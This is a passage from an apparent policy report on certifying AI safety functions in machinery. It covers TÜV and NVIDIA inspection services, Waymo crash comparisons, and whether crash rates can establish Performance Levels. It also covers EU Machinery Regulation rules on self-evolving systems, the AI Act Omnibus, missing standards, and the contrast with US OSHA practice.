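The TÜV technical inspection companies test everything from cars to solar panels, and several of them want to certify AI. According to Juergens (2026), in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, their joint TÜV AI.Lab is still developing quality criteria and test methods, and finds it hard to assess risks that nobody can foresee. The TÜV companies expect the work to be lucrative, which gives them a commercial reason to offer certificates early, although doing so could damage their reputation.

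Other services are already available, but they certify different things. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. The certificate covers management processes at one of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng's research and development centres. An auditor has confirmed that the centre has procedures for developing AI safely, but not that any particular model detects pedestrians. TÜV Austria's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises independent AI certification through a venture called TRUSTIFAI. TÜV SÜD has introduced a test mark for "low risk" AI, whose criteria include robustness and functional safety. One of its examples is a group of mobile robots that coordinate their routes through a factory. If separate sensors protect people from those robots, the AI that receives the mark is outside the safety function,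 and its mistakes mainly affect how often the sensors have to act.

In October 2026, TÜV SÜD and the consulting firm Accenture presented a concept called the Physical AI Safety Suite, which uses technology from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The suite combines AI agents with simulated copies of factories and warehouses, according to the Chinese newswire 财联社's report *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证* (2026). It examines the safety of the site layout, the operation of the robot fleet and the work of each robot. TÜV SÜD expects digital procedures to let plants start production up to 30 per cent earlier. It remains responsible for the independent assessment and certification.

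Such a simulation could be good at checking assessed limits. For instance, it could show, before a new rack is built, that the rack would leave the hall vehicle too little room to stop. It is less suited to establishing a trained detector's miss rate, which would require validating the simulator. The promised 30 per cent figure refers to time rather than accidents.

NVIDIA also has a laboratory that inspects robots and vehicles other companies develop with Halos, NVIDIA's safety system. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) calls it the first inspection programme of its kind accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body, and describes its inspections as a foundation for later certification. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025) lists the laboratory as a "Type C (second party)" body, so it is not an independent third party. One customer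 is Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit. According to Tech Briefs, Agility and NVIDIA will check Digit's safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 before a third party certifies the robot. TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no thresholds, so the third party will still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

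Driverless taxis provide far more data than any machine. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same cities, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes that other road users caused.

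The table shows the main results. The number of Waymo crashes in the first three rows is calculated from the company's published differences. The 95 per cent confidence ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, with the human figure taken as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | With driverless cars | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
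| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The company produced this comparison itself, so its choices deserve scrutiny. It raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to account for crashes not reported to the police, assuming that 32 per cent go unreported. That is a national estimate and may not suit these cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The company makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

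*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons with similar results, including one that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles and another based on insurance claims, which do not depend on police reporting. It also notes that such comparisons need an operator's mileage, so they cover only companies that publish it. One fleet's good record is not evidence about the safety of a competitor's fleet with different sensors and software.

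Estimates for the whole industry are rougher. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts the rate at 9.4 incidents per million driverless miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The number of incidents nearly doubled, but the distance driven more than tripled. The paper estimated the 2025 mileage from Waymo's market share, using two figures, 49 and 68 per cent. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4 and 7, so the rate probably did fall, though by an uncertain amount.

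The measured rate also depends heavily on which events are counted. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. This rate of 5.6 per million miles is about 500 times the rate of serious-injury crashes in Waymo's data. Operators have to report even slight contact. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of the collisions between vehicles or involving only one vehicle, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

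Data on the most severe crashes are still sparse in any one city. In a June 2026 update, Waymo reported statistically significant reductions in crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles, with 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. The driverless cars had none, but a fleet of average human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

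### Why a low crash rate does not establish a Performance Level

The crash record can be converted into a PFH, but the result is easy to over-interpret. If the driverless cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they drove for about 18 million hours, and the seven crashes with injured pedestrians amount to 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This rate and the upper end of the range are both within the band for PL d. The same calculation gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ for human drivers, which would be PL b.

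But a PL limits dangerous failures, whereas the record counts injuries. A car may fail to detect a pedestrian who then jumps back onto the pavement, and nobody reports it. If one in ten missed pedestrians were injured, the seven crashes would correspond to 70 misses, or 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the cars would be at PL b as well. Counting injuries can also overstate the number of dangerous failures, because in some of the seven crashes the car may have detected the pedestrian promptly but been unable to avoid them. Only an analysis of each crash and near miss could show how many dangerous failures there were.

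The record of 271.3 million miles also combines different software versions, including some no longer in use. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* distinguishes three versions in eleven months. Operating conditions have changed too, because Waymo has merged service areas around San Francisco and begun serving airports. The older miles are therefore weak evidence about the current version.

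Conditions also differ between cities. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the roads Waymo uses in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet's crash rate could therefore fall if it moved from San Francisco to Phoenix, even if its software didn't improve.

A citywide average also spreads the risk across very many people, whereas in the factory hall the same 200 employees meet the vehicle every day. The required PL depends on the risk to a person in the danger zone, not on how well a human driver would do.

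The crash data therefore support a modest version of the second condition, that the complete car, with all its sensors, harms fewer people on average than human drivers do. They do not show that its person detection meets a target set in advance. They also do not show that the cars always stay within assessed limits, since a car could exceed a speed limit many times before anyone is hurt. Comparing crash rates is now a well-developed way to assess these cars, but it produces an answer only after years on public roads.

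### When such data can still justify deployment

Regulators and operators can sensibly choose between driverless and human-driven taxis by comparing how many people each harms, without needing a PL. Based on their records, human drivers would have about 34 crashes that injure pedestrians over the next 100 million miles, and driverless taxis would have between one and five if conditions and software stay comparable. Delaying driverless taxis until they are proven to meet an absolute target would cause more injuries than it prevented.

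Whether this reasoning applies to a machine depends on what the AI would replace. Suppose a forklift driver overlooks a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters, and a camera gives a timely warning in 90 per cent of those cases. The camera would prevent nine accidents in ten, though its miss rate is far too high for a safety function. The gain would disappear if drivers who trusted the camera looked around less and overlooked ten times as many people. Comparing accident rates before and after installation would include this effect, but testing on a stationary machine would not.

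On the hall vehicle, the camera model would replace a laser scanner or a radar rather than a human driver. It should therefore be compared with a device such as the Leuze radar, which has fewer than two dangerous breakdowns in 100 million hours. A camera model that did better than human drivers could still make the hall more dangerous if it were less reliable than the sensor it replaced.

Operators can limit the harm from a mistaken belief about a system's reliability by deploying only a few units at first. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), companies commonly introduce a new type of driverless vehicle in small numbers and add more if no surprises occur. Bishop and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, consider this unavoidable because any claim of very high reliability may turn out to be wrong. They use conservative Bayesian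 inference to limit the risk at each stage.

Suppose the manufacturer of the hall vehicle believes its model misses one person in ten million, but the true figure is one in 100,000. Ten vehicles running non-stop would miss about nine people in a year, enough to expose the error if somebody recorded them. A thousand vehicles would miss nearly 900. If the first ten vehicles kept their laser scanners, the manufacturer could learn the true figure without relying on those people to get out of the way.

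## What European law requires and who checks it

To sell the hall vehicle in the European Union, a manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets EU machinery law. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it.

Annex III of the regulation sets out the essential health and safety requirements, which state what a machine must achieve and mostly leave the means to the manufacturer. A machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Depending on the type of machine, either the manufacturer or a notified body (an independent organisation authorised under EU law) then assesses whether the machine meets the requirements.

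### The rules for control systems

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers control systems. Some of its rules apply to every machine, and others only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The table relates the main rules to the three conditions from 2021.

| Rule | Machines | Related condition |
|---|---|---|
| The risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions | All | Assessed limits |
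| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase | All | Assessed limits |
| The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | Assessed limits |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Self-evolving | Assessed limits |
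| Faults and errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations | All | Reliability |
| A log of interventions and safety software versions covers five years after each upload | All | Assessability |
| Software-based safety systems record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data remain available for one year | Self-evolving | Assessability |

The rule on task and movement space covers less than the first condition, because assessed limits also include speed, force and demand rate. A vehicle that drives at two metres per second in empty aisles may never leave its movement space, but it would still break the law, because the regulation also requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations in general.

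The regulation prohibits only changes that could create a hazard, so a machine may continue learning within that limit. The packaging robot could go on improving the way it stacks parts, provided it did not trigger its weight limiter too often. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

None of these rules sets a numerical reliability target. Read literally, the rule on faults and errors allows no dangerous failures at all, which is impossible to guarantee even with a PL e system. However, under a general principle in Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the machine must come as close to it as possible. Arguing that no camera model can do better than one miss in 10,000 would not be enough if a laser scanner could protect people more reliably. In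 practice, numerical targets come from standards such as ISO 13849-1. Where no standard covers a trained model, the manufacturer has to justify the target, and a notified body may have to judge that justification.

The two record-keeping rules help authorities investigate an accident, but how much they help depends on what the machine records. At ten images a second, a hall vehicle running non-stop takes about 315 million images a year, and Section 1.2.1 does not specify whether the manufacturer has to keep them. If the vehicle stored only the model's outputs, an investigator could not tell an empty aisle from a missed person, because both would be recorded as "nobody there". The two retention periods also differ, so three years after an accident an authority could still establish which software version the vehicle had been running, but the record of its decisions might be gone.

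The technical documentation is another source of evidence. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the developers tested and validated the system. Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. They would learn little from a neural network's source code about which people the model fails to detect.

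### When a notified body must examine the machine

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always require a notified body. Manufacturers of products in Part B can do without one if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Safety components are sold separately and can be software. Item 6 covers machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately.

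The criteria for Part A show how EU law deals with the third condition. A category is listed there if it poses a serious potential risk and meets at least one further criterion, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the risk assessment methods for a new technology. Mattiuzzo and colleagues would keep a safety function off the market until there was a method for assessing it. The regulation instead allows a manufacturer to apply to a notified body for assessment, even though that body may not have a proven method either.

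The manufacturer can choose among three procedures, which differ in what the notified body examines and in how they treat later changes.

| Procedure | What the notified body examines | What happens after a change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination | The technical documentation and at least one specimen, with appropriate tests | A change that may affect conformity needs additional approval |
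| Full quality assurance | The manufacturer's system for design, testing and production, with documentation for one model of each product category | The manufacturer must report changes to the quality system |
| Unit verification | One individual machine, with appropriate tests | The certificate covers the machine as examined |

In a type examination, the notified body first checks whether the documentation shows an adequate design. If the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, the notified body checks whether they were applied correctly. If the manufacturer has not followed them, the notified body must check whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential requirements. A certificate is valid for at most five years, and the notified body must keep track of changes in the state of the art that could call the certificate into question.

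The notified body could stage a few hundred encounters to test the hall vehicle's detector, but not the 30 million needed to show PL d by testing alone, so it would have to rely largely on the manufacturer's test records and safety argument. If no standard exists, the regulation explicitly lets the notified body choose the tests for unit verification, so two bodies could require very different evidence.

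Full quality assurance may appeal to a manufacturer who expects to retrain the model often, because it does not require separate approval for each new version. The notified body audits the manufacturer periodically and may make unannounced visits, but these checks mainly concern how the company develops its models rather than how often the models fail to detect people.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), which record positions agreed among the notified bodies, confirm that item 6 requires these bodies to assess only the embedded system, not the complete machine. For the hall vehicle, that would be the person detection. However, its reliability target depends on two assumptions from the manufacturer's assessment of the whole vehicle: ten demands an hour and a speed of one metre per second. A notified body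 that accepted these assumptions without checking them could approve a detector against the wrong target.

Notified bodies also have a duty of confidentiality. They may publish their evaluation reports only with the manufacturer's agreement, although the Commission and national authorities can obtain the results. Other notified bodies learn of refused certificates and can request copies of issued ones, but they might not learn which tests convinced the body that issued them. This could slow the development of common methods.

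### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, although *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) lists the rules on it among the law's central features. The term clearly covers a safety function that keeps learning in operation, but whether it also covers a frozen model is disputed. The frozen case matters far more in practice because developers freeze most models before release.

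Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broad reading. It argues that a model is unpredictable because it learns its behaviour, and that it remains so after its parameters are frozen. One of its examples is a pre-trained network that detects anomalies in manufacturing equipment and responds to patterns it has never encountered. On this reading, nearly every safety function based on machine learning needs assessment by a notified body. Intertek sells assessment services and would benefit from that outcome, but its argument also fits the purpose of Part A, because risk assessment methods are uncertain for frozen models too.

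The wording better supports the narrow reading, because a frozen model does not evolve by itself after release. Annex III refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's life, and the recitals describe machines that can learn to perform new actions. *The interplay between the new Machinery Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) reports that one amendment proposed during the negotiations would have limited the law to AI systems that can evolve during regular operation. Items 5 and 6 do not contain that restriction. Supporters of the broad reading can infer that legislators rejected it, while their opponents can reply that "self-evolving" already expresses it.

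Both readings have awkward results. The broad one would probably include the decision tree in the die-casting plant, even though engineers can check it with recognised methods. Under the narrow one, items 5 and 6 would cover very few products, because ISO/IEC TR 5469 already advises against continuing learning in safety functions.

The table shows the consequences for the hall vehicle's frozen person detector.

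| How the detector reaches the market | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells it separately | Notified body always compulsory (Part A, item 5) | Notified body compulsory unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements (Part B, item 15) |
| The vehicle's manufacturer develops it and builds it in | Notified body always compulsory for the detector (Part A, item 6) | Manufacturer assesses the vehicle itself |

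Item 15 of Part B covers protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use AI. A supplier of a separate camera detector would therefore need a notified body on either reading until a suitable harmonised standard exists. The readings differ when the manufacturer builds its own detector into the vehicle, because Annex I does not list driverless transport vehicles. On the narrow reading, the same model with the same miss rate would need an outside assessment if a supplier sold it separately, but not if the vehicle's manufacturer had developed it. The risk to people in the hall does not justify this difference.

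The narrow reading would also exempt a vehicle with a frozen model from the one-year record of decisions and the specific rule on task and movement space. The general rules on hazards, faults and the five-year software log would still apply. Until a court or the legislators settle which reading applies, a manufacturer who plans for the broad one is less likely to have to withdraw a product later, but pays for an assessment it may not need.

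### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was meant to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation, so the manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety component would have had to meet both laws. The Act has detailed obligations for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Most of the Act, including the obligations for high-risk systems, does not apply directly to products in Section B. But the Act's classification rule still determines which AI systems in machines count as high-risk.

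Article 3 of the Omnibus requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself under powers granted by the legislators. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend this period by two months. The Commission therefore has to present the final text by early June 2028, or by early April if it allows for an extension.

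The new requirements would cover much that section 1.2.1 does not, particularly training data and monitoring after sale. They are unlikely to set a number for the second condition, meeting reliability targets. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not define that level for a person detector, so a delegated act could reflect the Act faithfully without setting a maximum miss rate.

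The dispute over frozen models also affects which systems these acts cover. The acts apply only to high-risk AI, and the AI Act classifies a safety component as high-risk only if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. If the narrow reading is correct, the hall vehicle with its built-in frozen detector does not need one, so it would avoid both the notified body and the new AI requirements. This weakness predates the Omnibus, because the same classification rule applied when machinery was in Section A.

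The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Components whose failure endangers people or property also count. A recital excludes AI that serves only user assistance, convenience or better performance. The German test bodies seem to use "assistance" differently, because they class the saw's hand-detecting camera as an assistance system even though it is clearly meant to prevent injuries. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, which Ahmadi and Haas (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing describe, date from 19 May 2026, two months before the new definition took effect.

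### Standards and guidance that are still missing

In January 2025, the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning. Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set deadlines of 20 January 2026 for the priority standards and 20 January 2034 for the follow-up work. EUROGIP, a French organisation that monitors occupational risks in Europe, reported in August 2026 that harmonised AI standards under the Machinery Regulation were not yet available (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

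Existing standards will cover only some of the new regulation's requirements. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, describes a review of about 670 standards for use under the regulation. The Commission intends to add restrictions where a standard does not cover a new requirement, such as those on AI. A manufacturer could therefore follow an approved standard for driverless vehicles and still have no presumption that the vehicle's AI conforms. Older certificates remain valid until they expire, but manufacturers may need a supplementary one for AI.

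The standardisation request requires standards to include suitable methods for assessing compliance, which the third condition also requires. Standards must also aim for equal performance regardless of gender, age or height, and consider people who depend on aids where this is reasonably practicable. An average miss rate for a person detector would hardly satisfy this, because it can hide a much higher risk to wheelchair users.

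Another criterion is that a harmonised machinery standard must not make conformity depend on a management system, because a well-organised company can still produce an unsafe machine. Mattiuzzo and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2021. This criterion may be difficult to reconcile with the Omnibus, because the delegated acts have to reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management. The Commission may have to revise its request or find another way to support those rules.

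Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform to the AI requirements in Annex III until machinery has its own AI standards. This helps only once the AI Act standards exist, and the Omnibus cites delays in preparing them as a reason for postponing the Act's obligations.

The Commission is also preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, with a subgroup working on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had published four chapters by 11 November 2026, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, which would be an obvious place to explain whether a frozen model is self-evolving. But the guide is not binding, so a court could disagree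 with it.

### One set of rules or a gap in protection

The machinery industry wanted a single law for AI in machines. Without the change, a manufacturer might have had to interpret two sets of requirements for the same person detector on a vehicle, possibly with two conformity assessments. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This matters particularly for small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 98 per cent of companies in the sector. Engineers also have a reason to prefer one procedure, because how reliable the detector must be depends on the vehicle's speed, braking and surroundings.

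Several industry position papers discussed at the April meeting called for delaying the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions, which include parts of section 1.2.1, until they matched another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission replied that it foresaw no delay and was giving priority to the necessary standards. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case those standards were late. The argument for delay is strongest where a manufacturer needs a standard to avoid assessment by a notified body, because a late standard then adds cost without making the machine safer.

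The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes the new arrangement. In Social Europe, it describes a forklift whose AI system should brake automatically before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise the person, and only the driver's braking prevents an accident. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC fears that such machines will lack AI-specific safeguards until August 2028, and that the Commission may then adopt weaker ones.

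ETUC points out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. A recital in the Omnibus confirms that manufacturers could integrate the Act's checks into their existing procedures. ETUC also objects that standards cannot replace legal obligations. A manufacturer may follow an AI Act standard voluntarily, but an authority cannot enforce a safeguard that the Machinery Regulation does not contain.

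The transfer to the Machinery Regulation explains only part of the gap. Under the original timetable, all of the AI Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed the obligations for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, including for products that remain in Section A, such as lifts, so machinery would have had to wait until then even without the transfer. The transfer makes a difference if the Commission is late, because the obligations for machinery depend on a delegated act, whereas those for lifts apply automatically on that date. Social Europe reports that the Commission has launched a proposal for the act, but that nobody yet knows exactly how it will reflect each safeguard.

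ETUC also somewhat understates the existing law when it writes that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, a notified body must assess any self-evolving safety function, and a record of the function's decisions must be kept for one year. But if the forklift's model is frozen and the narrow reading is correct, neither rule applies to it. Even where the record is compulsory, its stated purpose is to demonstrate conformity to national authorities, and section 1.2.1 gives drivers and safety representatives no right to see it. ETUC's example therefore shows a weakness that a delegated act might not fix, even if it is adopted on time.

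### The American approach

The United States places the main duty on employers. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires them to protect workers from dangerous machines, but manufacturers generally do not need its approval to sell one. An American factory could put the hall vehicle into service without an outside assessment. If OSHA later inspected the factory, perhaps after an accident, it would hold the employer responsible for inadequate protection. Companies can therefore try new safety technology sooner, but workers may be exposed to its risks before anyone independent has examined it.

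In 1988, OSHA allowed certain presses to start automatically when a sensor showed that the operator's hands had left the danger zone, provided that a third party recognised by OSHA validated the safety system. OSHA reported that by 2007 no organisation had agreed to validate these systems and factories had not adopted the technique. The same could happen in Europe if notified bodies declined to examine trained person detectors because they had no accepted method for doing so. Items 5 and 6 would then keep those detectors off the market, even though no legislator had banned them.
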